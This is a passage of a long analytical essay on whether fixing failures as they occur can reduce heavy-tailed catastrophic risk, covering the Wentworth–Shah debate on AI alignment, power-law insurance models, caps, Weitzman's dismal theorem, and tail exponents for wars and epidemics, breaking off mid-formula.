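# Whether fixing failures as they arise can reduce heavy-tailed catastrophic risk

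## The question and the terms it needs

Iterative correction means waiting for a failure, finding its cause and removing that cause, then doing the same for the next failure. Air accident investigators work this way when they trace a crash to a faulty part and regulators order airlines to replace it. Programmers do the same when they fix bugs that users report. The practice suits failures that recur, because one fix can prevent many of them. Its value against catastrophe is less certain, because the worst failure of a dam, a power grid or a new technology may be one that nobody has seen before, and investigators cannot study it until it happens.

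In early 2020, researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, disagreed about this question. Some expected developers to remove most of the risk by fixing problems as they came up. Asya Bergal listed this expectation first among the sources of optimism she found in interviews that the research group AI Impacts held with relatively optimistic researchers. Her conclusions appear in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest by Rohin Shah, who was one of the interviewees. John Wentworth's post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* (2020) made the opposing case. Wentworth argued that this expectation is incompatible with believing that the risk lies mainly in the tail, among the rarest events, and in the comments he called the two beliefs "mutually exclusive".

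The disagreement began under an earlier post, Wentworth's *Alignment as Translation* (2020), about how hard it is to put human wishes into terms a machine can act on. Shah suggested there that if mistranslation were the main danger, developers could build systems that act slowly and reversibly, and switch them off when something went wrong. He guessed that this would eliminate about 95% of the problems. Wentworth answered that eliminating 95% of problems might yield less than 10% of the economic value, perhaps less than 1%, and would remove only a small fraction of the risk. Shah replied that a system with 95% of the risk removed could help people design a successor with 99% removed, and so on until almost none remained. Wentworth thought it more likely that the gains would shrink with each round, from 95% to 96% to 96.5%, without ever reaching the failures that mattered.

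The two were partly counting different things. Removing 95% of the problems removes 95% of the risk only if the remaining problems are, on average, no worse than the ones removed. Working out how much worse they might be takes a little probability theory.

### Sizes, return periods and expected harm

Human height is a standard example of a thin-tailed quantity. If a country's men average 175 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, a bell curve puts roughly one man in 30,000 above 203 cm, and every further centimetre cuts the chance by a larger factor than the one before. Extreme heights therefore contribute almost nothing to the total. The tallest person on record stood 272 cm, just over one and a half times the average, and adding him to a room of a thousand men would raise the average height in the room by about a millimetre.

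*Tail Events and Black Swans*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, contrasts shark attacks with forest fires. A shark cannot usually attack many people at once, so the deadliest attacks make up a small share of all deaths from shark attacks. A forest is highly connected and fire spreads from tree to tree, so a few fires may account for most of the area burned, and a forecast of the next fire's severity can be wrong by orders of magnitude.

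A power law is the simplest mathematical description of such losses. If *m* is the smallest loss worth counting, the chance that a given fire causes a loss larger than *x* is

P(loss > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^α, for *x* of at least *m*.

α is the tail exponent, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Multiplying the size by ten always divides the chance of an event at least that large by 10^α, whether the step is from $1 million to $10 million or from $1 billion to $10 billion. With height, by contrast, the chance falls by a larger factor at each successive step.

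The return period of a loss is the average time between events of at least that size. It equals one divided by the yearly number of events times the chance that an event is that large. Take an imaginary region with ten fires a year that each cost at least $1 million:

| Loss of at least | Return period if α = 1 | Return period if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 year | 10 years |
| $100 million | 10 years | 1,000 years |
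| $1 billion | 100 years | 100,000 years |

Thirty years of records would probably include no billion-dollar fire in either case, even though such a fire is a thousand times more likely in one than in the other.

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. With α = 2, it is $2 million per fire, or $20 million a year for the region. With α = 1, each tenfold band of sizes ($1 million to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million and so on) adds the same amount. Without an upper limit on size, the sum is infinite when α is 1 or less. In practice, a cap keeps it finite. A cap is a physical, legal or designed upper limit on the harm one event can do, such as the value of everything in the region that can burn.

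A heavy tail does not by itself mean that most expected harm comes from the largest events. That depends on the tail share, the fraction of expected harm that comes from events above a given size *x*. For an uncapped power law with minimum size *m* and α above 1, the tail share is (*m*/*x*)^(α−1). In the region with α = 2, fires above $100 million account for only 1% of expected harm. With α = 1.1, they account for 63%, although fewer than one fire in 150 is that large. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* makes the same point about future sources of suffering, that a fat tail does not necessarily put the bulk of a distribution in a tiny sliver. Anyone who argues that heavy tails make correction futile therefore has to defend a claim about the tail share, rather than just point to a few large events on a graph.

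### Two meanings of "long tail"

Chris Anderson popularised a quite different use of "long tail" in *Wired* in 2004. He applied it to businesses such as Amazon, which can profit by selling a few copies each of many obscure products. No single product in that tail sells much, but together they matter because there are so many.

Failures can have a heavy tail of sizes or of kinds. A heavy tail of sizes is a distribution of harm per event in which very large events are rare but not negligible, as with the fires above. A kind of failure here means a set of failures that share one cause, so that one successful fix removes them all. A heavy tail of kinds is a very large number of these, each rare, whose combined frequency is still high. For example, ten thousand kinds of failure that each occur once in a thousand years together produce an average of ten failures a year, which could all be minor.

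Wentworth's post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* starts with the sizes of events, using the story of a fire insurer, and then moves to kinds of events. When pressed in the comments, he said that real long-tail problems mostly come from large numbers of unrelated corner cases with significant but limited consequences. He said enormous events are usually not the source, because there is a limit to how large events can be. He made an exception for existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, where the magnitude of a single rare event matters most. This concession is important because the infinite sum applies only to sizes and most of the practical examples concern kinds.

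It can be hard to tell from data whether the many rare items dominate. Michael Nielsen compared an idealised graph of Amazon's book sales by rank with one of Wikipedia edits by contributor's rank. The curves look alike, and both seem to have a long tail, but they behave very differently. By Nielsen's test, even Amazon's sales only just qualify as a long tail.

Shah disputed that this applies to existential risk from AI. He granted that AI systems would go on making dumb mistakes, some of them perhaps deadly, and that fixing problems would not eliminate most of that risk. But he thought it very hard to cause an existential catastrophe by mistake. He argued that a system would have to be trying to cause one, and that to succeed without past examples it would have to generalise very well, so it should also cope with rare situations. Wentworth replied that a system may generalise well in its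 predictions about the world but badly in its goals. Even if unlimited data and computing power made its predictions as good as possible, he thought the translation of human wishes would still contain a long tail of errors. Shah basically agreed, but took this as a reason for research, not a forecast that things would go badly.

### The value of the last few percent

Wentworth came to the subject through economics. In *Value of the Long Tail*, posted on 26 February 2020, he imagined a self-driving car that works on 99% of trips and needs a human to step in to prevent an accident on the rest. He guessed that such a car would yield less than 10% of the value of full automation, and maybe less than 1%, because somebody would still have to sit at the wheel on every trip in case it went wrong. Cruise control and automatic emergency braking are worth something, but far less than giving every worker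 in the United States back the roughly one hour that the average commute takes each weekday.

His other example came from experience at a mortgage start-up that wanted to automate loan approval. The company estimated, correctly, that it could automate at least 90% of the approval conditions, weighted by how often they came up. But most loans had some "hair" on them, such as income from a side job, alimony, a government subsidy with its own paperwork, a roof repair in progress, or an ex-spouse on the title. Each oddity was uncommon, but there were many of them. If a loan has twenty places where something odd can turn up, each with an independent 5% chance, about 64% of loans will have at least one oddity. Loans with an oddity needed a human, so the company could not offer the instant answers that would have made automation worthwhile.

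The problem would be smaller if one person could supervise many cars or many loans, but Wentworth gave two reasons why this often fails. A remote supervisor may not react in time to prevent a crash, and a loan officer may need the whole file to judge one document, because that document may be acceptable only if another condition holds.

Shah preferred to describe such cases with a threshold, a failure rate below which a product becomes worth using. In his made-up example, a product captures 1% of its potential market at a failure rate of 0.1%, 50% at 0.01%, and 99% at 0.001%. On this model the early fixes earn little, as Wentworth said, but fixing and testing can still bring the failure rate below the threshold. How low the threshold is, and whether ordinary testing can reach it, varies by field. I think this is consistent with the mortgage story, in which the company stopped before reaching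 the threshold.

A product's value and the risk it poses are also not always linked. When liability law works, whoever could have prevented a harm to others pays for it, so a dangerous car is also unprofitable for its maker. Wentworth listed cases in which that link is missing: the product is unreliable but endangers no one, the law is poor, or nobody knows that the danger exists. The mortgage company lost only money, so its experience is evidence that removing most problems can leave most of the value unrealized, but it has no direct bearing on catastrophe.

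### The argument in steps

Applied to risk, Wentworth's case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most expected harm lies in events larger or rarer than any yet seen.
2. Iterative correction removes only causes that have already shown themselves.
3. The causes of small failures differ from the causes of large ones.

Therefore, iterative correction leaves most of the expected harm in place.

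Correction, almost by definition, removes only causes that have already been observed. But a fix can also prevent failures other than the one that prompted it. An engineer who replaces a brittle alloy after a minor crack may also prevent a later collapse that the same alloy would have caused. A smaller failure or near miss that shares part of its cause with a possible catastrophe is a precursor, and where precursors are common, correction can cut the risk of disasters that have never happened. Wentworth rules this out by assuming, in the insurance story, that fires of different sizes tend to have different causes. For a heavy tail of kinds, the matching assumption is that fixing one kind of failure does nothing to prevent the others, whatever their size.

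The answer also depends on what counts as waiting for a failure. Wentworth guessed that people who build highly reliable software "basically never" do so by patching a buggy program until the problems stop. They write formal specifications and proofs, and design tests to break the system. Shah drew the opposite lesson from the software industry, where the largest companies ship buggy programs, fix them as they go and create enormous value. Wentworth agreed about the value but replied that such software is not highly reliable and does not need to be. His conclusion therefore does not rule out looking for failures before they occur, and he did not insist that mathematical guarantees are the only remedy.

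The conclusion is about a share of the harm, so it is weaker than some of Wentworth's wording. If 60% of expected harm lies in unseen events, correction might still remove the other 40%, a large gain by most standards. The relevant quantity is residual harm, the expected harm per unit of time that remains after engineers have fixed the failures seen so far. Wentworth's flat statement that iteration cannot handle long tails is true only if residual harm stays near its starting level, or at least above what people can accept.

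Residual harm also changes with time, because the set of events "yet seen" grows. Given long enough, even a failure with a return period of a thousand years will probably occur, and engineers can then remove its cause, but only if the failure leaves somebody able to apply the lesson.

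## An insurer with infinite expected losses

The fire insurer in *What's Hard About Long Tails?* earns $2.5 million a month, and its claims follow a power law. Claims are small in most months, but they reach around $5 million about once a year and around $25 million about once a decade. For large N, the company sees around N million dollars of claims every N^1.5 months. Wentworth put its expected profit in a random month at negative infinity, ignoring bankruptcy law and other points at which the model breaks down. Each month's claims are finite, but their expected value is infinite, so the company eventually goes broke.

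After each big fire, the company then finds a way to prevent that sort of fire from happening again. Because Wentworth assumed that fires of different sizes have separate causes, preventing the yearly ones does little about those that come once a decade or once a century. Within a few years the $5 million claims have nearly stopped, and within a few decades the $25 million claims have too. The company has now eliminated 95% of its fires, but Wentworth still calculates its expected value as negative infinity. He added, separately from the calculation, that the company may even be worse off because it has lost most of its "warning bells".

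He described himself at the top of the post as "more confident in the conclusion than in any particular model", and that caution was justified. The reasoning holds for an insurer with infinite expected losses, but the figures in the example make the expected losses finite, and fixing problems as they come up makes that insurer profitable.

### Taking a finite part from an infinite loss

Outcomes that are always finite can have an infinite average. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024), a review of the mathematics and its uses in finance, gives the example of dividing 1 by a number chosen at random between 0 and 1. The result is above 10 one time in ten, above 100 one time in a hundred, and above a million one time in a million. This is a power law with α = 1, so its expected value is infinite.

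Now take an insurer with an infinite expected loss and split that loss at some size *b*:

expected loss = (part from claims up to *b*) + (part from claims above *b*).

The first part cannot be larger than *b*, because no claim in it is larger than *b* and the probabilities add up to at most 1. So if the total is infinite, the second part must be infinite. Even if the company prevents every claim up to $25 million, or up to $25 trillion, its expected loss will still be infinite. Wentworth's second answer therefore follows from his first, whatever the company fixes.

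This argument proves too much. An insurer that had prevented every fire below $25 trillion would obviously be better off than one that had prevented none, yet both have an expected profit of negative infinity. Expected profit cannot reflect any improvement of this kind, so the fact that it stays the same is weak evidence that the improvement was worthless.

Chen and Wang describe ways to compare two losses that both have infinite means. By one method, a loss is better if it is never more likely than the other to exceed any given size, and is less likely to exceed some sizes. The insurer that prevents fires has the better loss by this test because it has removed some claims and added none. Another method, which they adapted from the economics of capital accumulation, ranks the outcomes of each loss from best to worst and averages the differences between outcomes of the same rank. This average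 can be finite because ranks at which the losses are equal contribute nothing. For an insurer with α = 0.5 and claims of at least $1 million every month, preventing all claims up to $25 million saves an average of $4 million a month by this method. That is more than the company's entire revenue, but the remaining expected loss is still infinite.

### The figures recalculated

The calculation below, which is not from the post or its comments, treats each month's claims as a single loss and assumes that every fix works completely.

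The list in *What's Hard About Long Tails?* gives return periods. If the company sees at least N million dollars of claims once every N^1.5 months, the chance that a given month is that bad is 1/N^1.5. This is a power law with α = 1.5, so the mean is finite. Wentworth offered the rule only for large N, and the simplest assumption for smaller claims is that it holds down to N = 1, so every month brings at least $1 million of claims. The mean of an uncapped power law with minimum *m* is α*m*/(α − 1), or $3 million a month here. With revenue of $2.5 million, the company loses $0.5 million in an average month. It does eventually go broke, as Wentworth said, but raising premiums by 20% would let it break even.

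If the company instead prevents every claim up to $25 million, the remaining claims have an expected cost of $3 million × 25^−0.5, or $0.6 million a month, and the company earns $1.9 million a month. That removes 99.2% of claims, slightly more than Wentworth's story requires. If the company prevents only the smallest 95% of claims, those up to about $7.4 million, the remaining expected loss is $1.1 million a month and the profit is $1.4 million. In both cases, correction makes a failing business profitable, even under Wentworth's assumption that preventing small fires does nothing about large ones.

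The infinite mean comes from a mathematical note in the post, where Wentworth wrote that events with a probability density proportional to 1/x^k, with k above 1 and no more than 2, are always finite but have an infinite expectation. This is correct, and 1.5 lies in that range. But k describes the density, the relative chance of a loss very close to *x*, whereas the 1.5 in the insurer's list is a tail exponent, which describes how often losses reach *x* or more. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a survey by the physicist Newman, shows that the tail exponent is always one less than the density exponent. The insurer's return periods therefore correspond to a density proportional to 1/x^2.5, which has a finite mean. Wentworth seems to have used the tail exponent as k.

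The two readings describe very different companies:

| Claims in a month of at least | Return period if α = 1.5 (the list in the post) | Return period if α = 0.5 (density x^−1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 11 months | 2 months |
| $25 million | 10 years | 5 months |
| $100 million | 83 years | 10 months |
| $1 billion | 2,600 years | 2.6 years |
| $10 billion | 83,000 years | 8.3 years |

With α = 0.5, claims exceed revenue in 63% of months, which contradicts the statement that claims are low in most months. With α = 1.5, they exceed it in 25%. To eliminate the smallest 95% of its losses, the company with α = 0.5 would have to prevent every fire up to $400 million. It would still face a larger one every 20 months on average, which its revenue of $2.5 million a month could not cover.

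An infinite mean requires the once-a-decade claim to be at least ten times the yearly one. When α = 1, the return period is proportional to the size of the claim, so waiting ten times as long brings a claim ten times as large, and a smaller α makes the step larger. In Wentworth's example, the once-a-decade claim is only five times the yearly one, and those two claims alone give an α of about 1.43. The example would work with claims of $5 million once a year, $50 million once a decade and $500 million once a century. Each tenfold band of sizes would then add nearly $1 million to the expected monthly loss, without end, and the three bands between $5 million and $5 billion would already cost more than the company earns.

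An infinite mean would also show up in the company's accounts, as an average loss that climbs the longer the company keeps records. Newman explains that any real set of measurements has a finite average, but that the average can vary enormously from one set to the next and doesn't predict what another set will look like. With α = 0.5, the insurer should expect a $144 million claim once a year, which averages $12 million a month over the year. It should expect a $14.4 billion claim once a decade, which averages $120 million a month over the decade. With α = 1.5, the same two averages are $0.44 million and $0.20 million a month, so even the worst claims add less to the average as the record grows. Chen and Wang state the general result that the average of independent losses approaches a fixed value if the mean is finite and grows without limit if it is infinite.

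This would also undermine insurers' other way of handling large losses, which is to share them. Suppose two companies face independent fire losses that follow the same power law, and each agrees to pay half of the other's claims. With α = 1.5, sharing makes a very large loss about 29% less likely for each company. With α = 0.5, it makes one about 41% more likely, because each company is exposed to both companies' fires, and half of a very large loss is still enough to ruin it. Chen and Wang review work showing that, for power laws with α of 1 or less, sharing makes losses above any given size more likely, not only the largest ones, so any company that prefers smaller losses should refuse to share.

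They also point out that some measures of risk remain usable. Regulators of banks and insurers often look at value-at-risk, the loss that a company exceeds in only a chosen small share of periods, which is finite even when the mean is infinite. With α = 1.5, the loss that the insurer exceeds in one month out of a hundred is about $21.5 million before it starts preventing fires. This falls to zero once it has prevented all fires costing up to $25 million, since fewer than one month in a hundred still brings a claim. With α = 0.5, the figure is $10 billion both before and after. This supports Wentworth's conclusion for α = 0.5 without relying on the infinite mean.

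### The tail share

Correction can also fail when the mean is finite. What matters is the tail share, and its formula follows from a short calculation. For a power law with minimum *m*, the density at size *t* is

α*m*^α / *t*^(α+1).

To find the expected harm from events larger than *x*, multiply the density by *t* and add up over all sizes from *x* upwards. If α is above 1, the result is

α*m*^α *x*^(1−α) / (α − 1).

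Setting *x* equal to *m* gives the total expected harm, α*m*/(α − 1). Dividing the first expression by this total gives (*x*/*m*)^(1−α), or *x*^(1−α) if *x* is in multiples of the minimum. Newman derives the same formula to find the share of a country's wealth held by people with more than a given fortune.

It can also be written in terms of how rare the events are instead of how large. The largest events, making up a fraction *P* of all events, account for *P*^((α−1)/α) of the expected harm. The last column of the table uses this version to show how much harm remains after removing the smallest 95% of events.

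| α | Tail share above 10 times the minimum | Above 25 times | Above 100 times | Above 1,000 times | Left after removing the smallest 95% of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 79% | 72% | 63% | 50% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 32% | 20% | 10% | 3.2% | 37% |
| 2 | 10% | 4% | 1% | 0.1% | 22% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.16% | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 14% |

The last column is relevant to the exchange between Shah and Wentworth about removing 95% of the problems. If losses follow a power law and the fixes remove the smallest ones first, removing 95% of the events always leaves more than 5% of the harm. The remaining share is about 14% when α = 3, which most people would call a success, but about three-quarters when α = 1.1.

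Neither of those cases involves an infinite mean. An insurer with α = 1.1 and a minimum of $1 million has an expected loss of $11 million a month, and preventing every fire up to $25 million reduces this only to about $8 million. To cut its expected loss by 80%, it would have to prevent every fire up to $9.8 trillion, a size that occurs about once in four million years. The insurer with α = 1.5 achieves the same reduction by preventing fires up to $25 million, which it can learn about in a decade or so. Wentworth's conclusion is therefore close to the truth for α = 1.1 and badly wrong for α = 1.5, and the effectiveness of correction does not change abruptly at the point where the mean becomes infinite.

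The choice between these cases matters in practice because the estimates of α that Chen and Wang collected for catastrophes and large insurance claims fall on both sides of 1.

### What a cap changes

Commenters under *What's Hard About Long Tails?* objected that no insurer can face an unlimited claim. One supposed that every building the company covers burns down, at a cost of $10 billion. By Wentworth's rule, this happens once in a million months, or about 83,000 years. The commenter concluded that the expected loss is finite and the company profitable. Another pointed out that an insurer's liability cannot exceed the total of its policy limits, even though its observed claims could fit a power law perfectly. Extending the power law to sizes beyond the data is then a mistake.

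Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, make the same argument about banks. Operational losses, such as those from fraud, lawsuits and failed computer systems, have tails so heavy that their mean can appear infinite. But a bank worth $10 billion cannot lose more than $10 billion. They therefore count a $15 billion loss as $10 billion, since either would ruin the bank, and this keeps the expected loss finite.

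The same rule can be applied to the insurer by counting every monthly loss above $10 billion as exactly $10 billion. If *H* is the cap in millions of dollars and the minimum is $1 million, the expected monthly loss in millions is

1 + (1 − *H*^(1−α)) / (α − 1),

or 1 + ln *H* when α is exactly 1. With *H* = 10,000, this gives:

| α | Expected loss per month | Removed by preventing every claim up to $25 million | Still left |
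|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $199 million | $4 million (2%) | $195 million |
| 1 | $10.2 million | $3.2 million (32%) | $7.0 million |
| 1.1 | $7.0 million | $3.0 million (43%) | $4.0 million |
| 1.5 | $2.98 million | $2.4 million (81%) | $0.58 million |

The objection is right that a cap makes the expected loss finite in every row, but the cap adds much less to the case for correction. With α = 0.5, the company can prevent every fire up to $25 million and still expect to lose 98% as much as before. With α = 1.5, correction removes about four-fifths of the loss, but it did that without the cap too. The cap reduces the expected loss in that row by only $20,000 a month, and the company still loses $0.48 million a month until it starts preventing fires, so the commenter was wrong to think the cap makes it profitable.

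The cap changes the effect of correction most when α is close to 1. With α = 1.1, preventing claims up to $25 million removes 28% of the expected loss without a cap and 43% with one. The company still loses money, but anyone who ignored the cap would underestimate how much prevention helped.

When α is low, the expected loss depends heavily on the cap. Raising the cap from $10 billion to $1 trillion leaves the expected loss at about $3 million a month for α = 1.5, but increases it from $199 million to about $2 billion for α = 0.5. The insurer could not infer the cap from its records because, as Cirillo and Taleb stress, a tail with a cap far above the observed losses looks the same in the data as a tail with no cap. The insurer would have to set the cap using other knowledge, such as the value of the bank or of the insured buildings.

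The expected loss also depends on how the tail ends. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, distinguish three methods. The first rules out losses above the cap and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. The second, used in the table, counts every larger loss as equal to the cap. The third, which they prefer, bends the tail smoothly towards the cap. For the insurer with α = 0.5 and a $10 billion cap, the three methods give expected losses of $100 million, $199 million and about $176 million a month. Preventing claims up to $25 million removes between 2% and 4% of the expected loss in each case. With α = 1.5, all three give between $2.96 million and $2.98 million a month.

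Specialists disagree about whether to use infinite-mean models. Chen and Wang accept that the amount of money in the world is finite, but defend these models because they often fit the data better. They warn that cutting off or thinning the tail can produce varying or even misleading results. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) reports that such models fit a range of real losses better overall than finite-mean ones, but acknowledges that nobody can be sure that any real data came from an infinite-mean model. For the insurer, this choice matters less than the value of α. Whether the tail ends at $10 billion or never ends, correction up to $25 million achieves little if α is 0.5 and a lot if α is 1.5.

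A cap on one party's loss may not limit the losses of others. Cirillo and Taleb note that their cap applies to the bank's own loss, not to further losses that may spread through the financial system. Similarly, bankruptcy limits what a fire can cost the insurer but not what it can cost the town, and the uninsured part falls on homeowners or the government. Wentworth likewise remarked that a fire insurer might avoid the problem by leaving the very largest fires to the government. A limit on each contract may not limit the total either, since a fire that reaches a thousand insured houses triggers a thousand policies at once. Taleb and Cirillo point out that reinsurance contracts, which insurers buy to cover their own large claims, almost always have a maximum payout, but that a reinsurer can sell many of them against the same source of risk.

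A low enough cap on payouts protects the company, even though it doesn't prevent fires. With α = 1.5, the insurer breaks even with a cap of $16 million a month. With α = 0.5, the cap would have to be about $3.1 million, barely more than the insurer's monthly revenue, and its customers would bear nearly all of the harm. To reduce the harm itself, a cap has to limit the fire, for example by keeping buildings far enough apart that flames cannot spread between them.

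## Whether most expected harm lies in the tail in practice

The first premise of Wentworth's argument is that most expected harm lies in events larger or rarer than any yet seen. Whether this holds for a given hazard depends on α, the cap and how long people have kept records. The same quantities determine the value of the St. Petersburg gamble.

### The St Petersburg game

Nicolas Bernoulli posed the problem in 1713. In its usual modern form, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if heads comes on the first toss, $4 if it first comes on the second, $8 if it first comes on the third, and so on. Each extra toss doubles the prize and halves its probability, so every possible ending adds the same amount to the expected prize:

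½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The sum is infinite, yet few people would pay even $25 to play. The game has a tail exponent of 1, because a prize twice as large is always half as likely.

Now suppose the bank has only $1,048,576, the prize for getting heads on the twentieth toss, and pays out all of it if the player gets further. The first twenty endings still add $1 each to the expected value. The chance of getting further is 1 in 1,048,576, so all the later endings together add only $1, and the game is worth $21. A bank with about a billion dollars raises this only to $31, since each doubling of the bank adds $1. In 1777 the Comte de Buffon calculated that the game would exhaust all the money in France after 29 rounds.

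The cap makes the expected prize small, but rare wins still provide much of it. Prizes above $1,024 contribute $11 of the $21, although they occur in only one in 1,024 games on average. Someone who recorded 100 games would have a 91% chance of seeing no such prize, and would then have no direct evidence of more than half of the expected prize.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolas's cousin, explained the low price by arguing that extra money matters less to people who already have a lot. By the same principle, each further dollar lost matters more to people who have already lost most of what they had, so the harm can grow much faster than the loss in dollars.

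The economist Martin Weitzman used this principle in the "dismal theorem" of his 2009 paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He started with a scale parameter, a number that multiplies whatever disturbance people cause. In climate science this is roughly the climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put it at 2 to 4.5°C, with a best estimate of 3°C, but could not exclude much higher values. Weitzman combined 22 studies the panel had cited and took them to imply a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C.

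He then allowed for the greenhouse gases that warming releases from thawing permafrost and other soils. The sensitivity is 1.2/(1 − *g*), where *g* is the strength of the feedbacks, and by one estimate these releases add 0.067 to *g*. That raises a sensitivity of 7°C to 11.5°C and one of 10°C to 22.6°C. Weitzman rounded the results to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C within two centuries or so, and called them "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

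People who know the spread of a bell curve exactly can treat extreme outcomes as vanishingly rare. But if they have to estimate it from a few observations, they must average over many possible bell curves, and the widest ones account for most of the probability far from the centre. The result is a t-distribution, which has a power-law tail. Weitzman called this "tail fattening".

Weitzman then converted climate damage into lost welfare by applying the fat tail to the logarithm of consumption, so each further step into the tail divides people's consumption by a fixed factor. As consumption approaches zero, the value of one more unit of consumption grows exponentially with each step, while the probability falls only as a power law. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any power law, so the expected value of that extra unit is infinite.

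Weitzman had to limit the loss to get a usable answer, and he used a figure similar to the value that governments place on preventing one death, but for preventing the end of civilisation or of the natural world. The recommended policy depends heavily on this figure, which he thought was "presumably very big".

The infinite result comes from combining a fat tail with a particular view of how bad it is to lose nearly everything. The temperatures alone do not produce it. If a power law passed through Weitzman's two rounded estimates, its α would be about 2.3, which gives a finite average warming.

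### The assumptions behind the infinite loss

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He had used a simpler model to work through those conditions in a draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

A fat tail does not by itself make the expected loss infinite. Suppose the chance of consumption falling to 1/*x* of its normal level or lower is *x*^−α, so that each halving of consumption is 2^α times rarer. Suppose also that people's aversion to risk is η, a number above 1, and that each halving multiplies the welfare loss by 2^(η−1). The expected loss is finite if α is greater than η − 1, because the probability then falls faster than the loss grows. In one of Nordhaus's examples, η and α are both 2.5, so each halving is 2.8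 times worse but 5.7 times rarer, and the expected loss is finite. In another, η is 3.5 and α is 2, so each halving is 5.7 times worse but only four times rarer, and the expected loss is infinite.

Nordhaus also objected to letting the welfare loss grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. On that assumption, people should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 1 in 10^1,000,000. If losing everything is extremely but not infinitely bad, the expected loss is finite. He argued that evidence from past climates puts an upper limit on climate sensitivity, and that historical collapses in consumption do not have a fat enough tail for the theorem to apply.

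This does not refute the first premise, because Wentworth's argument needs only what Nordhaus called "weak tail dominance", in which the answer settles as analysts include rarer and rarer events, but the tail still has a large effect on it. In "strong tail dominance", the answer never settles. Weitzman (2011) likewise told his critics he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technical details.

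Nordhaus also makes a point more relevant to correction: the theorem contains no policies, so an infinite expected loss is not enough to choose between them. If the worst asteroids dominate the expected loss but nobody can stop them, they should not affect the choice. Policies should be compared by the harm they prevent, as with the insurer whose expected losses stayed infinite however many fires it prevented.

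Estimates of climate damage give mixed support to the dismal theorem. In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol used three widely used economic models to estimate tail exponents for the social cost of carbon, which is the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Results from two of the models did not support the theorem. Results from the third supported it under most estimation methods, but only when future damage counted nearly as much as present damage.

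### Whether learning thins the tail

A government that expects to learn more about the climate could start with a moderate policy and correct it later. But Weitzman wrote, in a passage that Nordhaus quoted, that the exposure to catastrophe "can never be fully learned away".

This is correct for the expected loss. In the standard version of the t-distribution, *n* independent observations give a tail exponent α of *n* − 1. More observations increase α, but the tail remains a power law, so the welfare loss still grows exponentially, faster than the tail probability shrinks.

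The probability of an extreme outcome, however, falls very quickly as observations accumulate. After three observations, the chance of a result that exceeds the average by more than ten times the estimated spread is about 1 in 200. After 11 observations it is about 1 in 1.3 million, and after 31 it is about 1 in 44 billion. The expected loss is infinite in all three cases, so an analyst who looked only at that would see no progress.

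It is less clear whether the climate allows this kind of learning. The calculation assumes repeated, independent observations of a process that stays the same, but the world will warm only once. Weitzman cited a commentary in *Science* arguing that a world 4°C warmer would be so unlike today's that nobody could easily predict where the warming would stop. If a feedback starts only at high temperatures, decades of measurements at lower temperatures may reveal little about it. The warning may also come too late for a midway correction, after the damage has become unavoidable. Weitzman considered a doubling of greenhouse gases essentially unavoidable within about 40 years, and expected concentrations to stay well above that level for at least a century afterwards.

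### Measured exponents for wars and pandemics

Historians have recorded enough wars and pandemics for statisticians to estimate α directly. Cirillo and Taleb's *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) covers 565 wars and mass killings from the years 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths, and fits a curve with a power-law tail to the 331 that killed more than 25,000 people. Clauset's *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) uses a narrower but more reliable set of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and fits a power law to the 51 with at least 7,061 battle deaths.

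Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, listed 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. They fitted the tail to the roughly 25 that killed more than 200,000.

| Record | Events in the fitted tail | Estimated α | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars and mass killings, 1–2015 | 331 | 0.67 | 0.57 to 0.80 |
| Wars between states, 1823–2003 | 51 | 0.53 | 0.39 to 0.67 |
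| Epidemics, 429 BC–2020 | 25 | 0.62 | 0.38 to 1.66 |

The ranges come from the researchers' published standard errors. All three estimates are below 1, the level at which an uncapped power law has an infinite mean, but the range for epidemics extends well above 1. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledged in a footnote that more data might yield a finite mean. They knew of only two other quantities as erratic as deaths from pandemics: deaths in war and banks' operational losses.

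The estimates also depend on what counts as one event. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) reports density exponents of about 1.5 to 1.7 for whole wars and about 2.5 for the separate events within a war, which correspond to tail exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 and 1.5. In a simulation, adding up events drawn from the distribution for separate events produced wars that fit the distribution for whole wars. The largest wars therefore account for most of the deaths when whole wars are compared, but attacks more than 100 times the minimum size cause only about 10% of the expected deaths when each attack is counted separately.

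### Estimating a mean that has a cap

Expected deaths cannot really be infinite, because no war or disease can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore needed a method that would keep the power-law fit but respect the cap. They converted each death toll *y* into

φ(*y*) = *L* − *H* ln[(*H* − *y*)/(*H* − *L*)],

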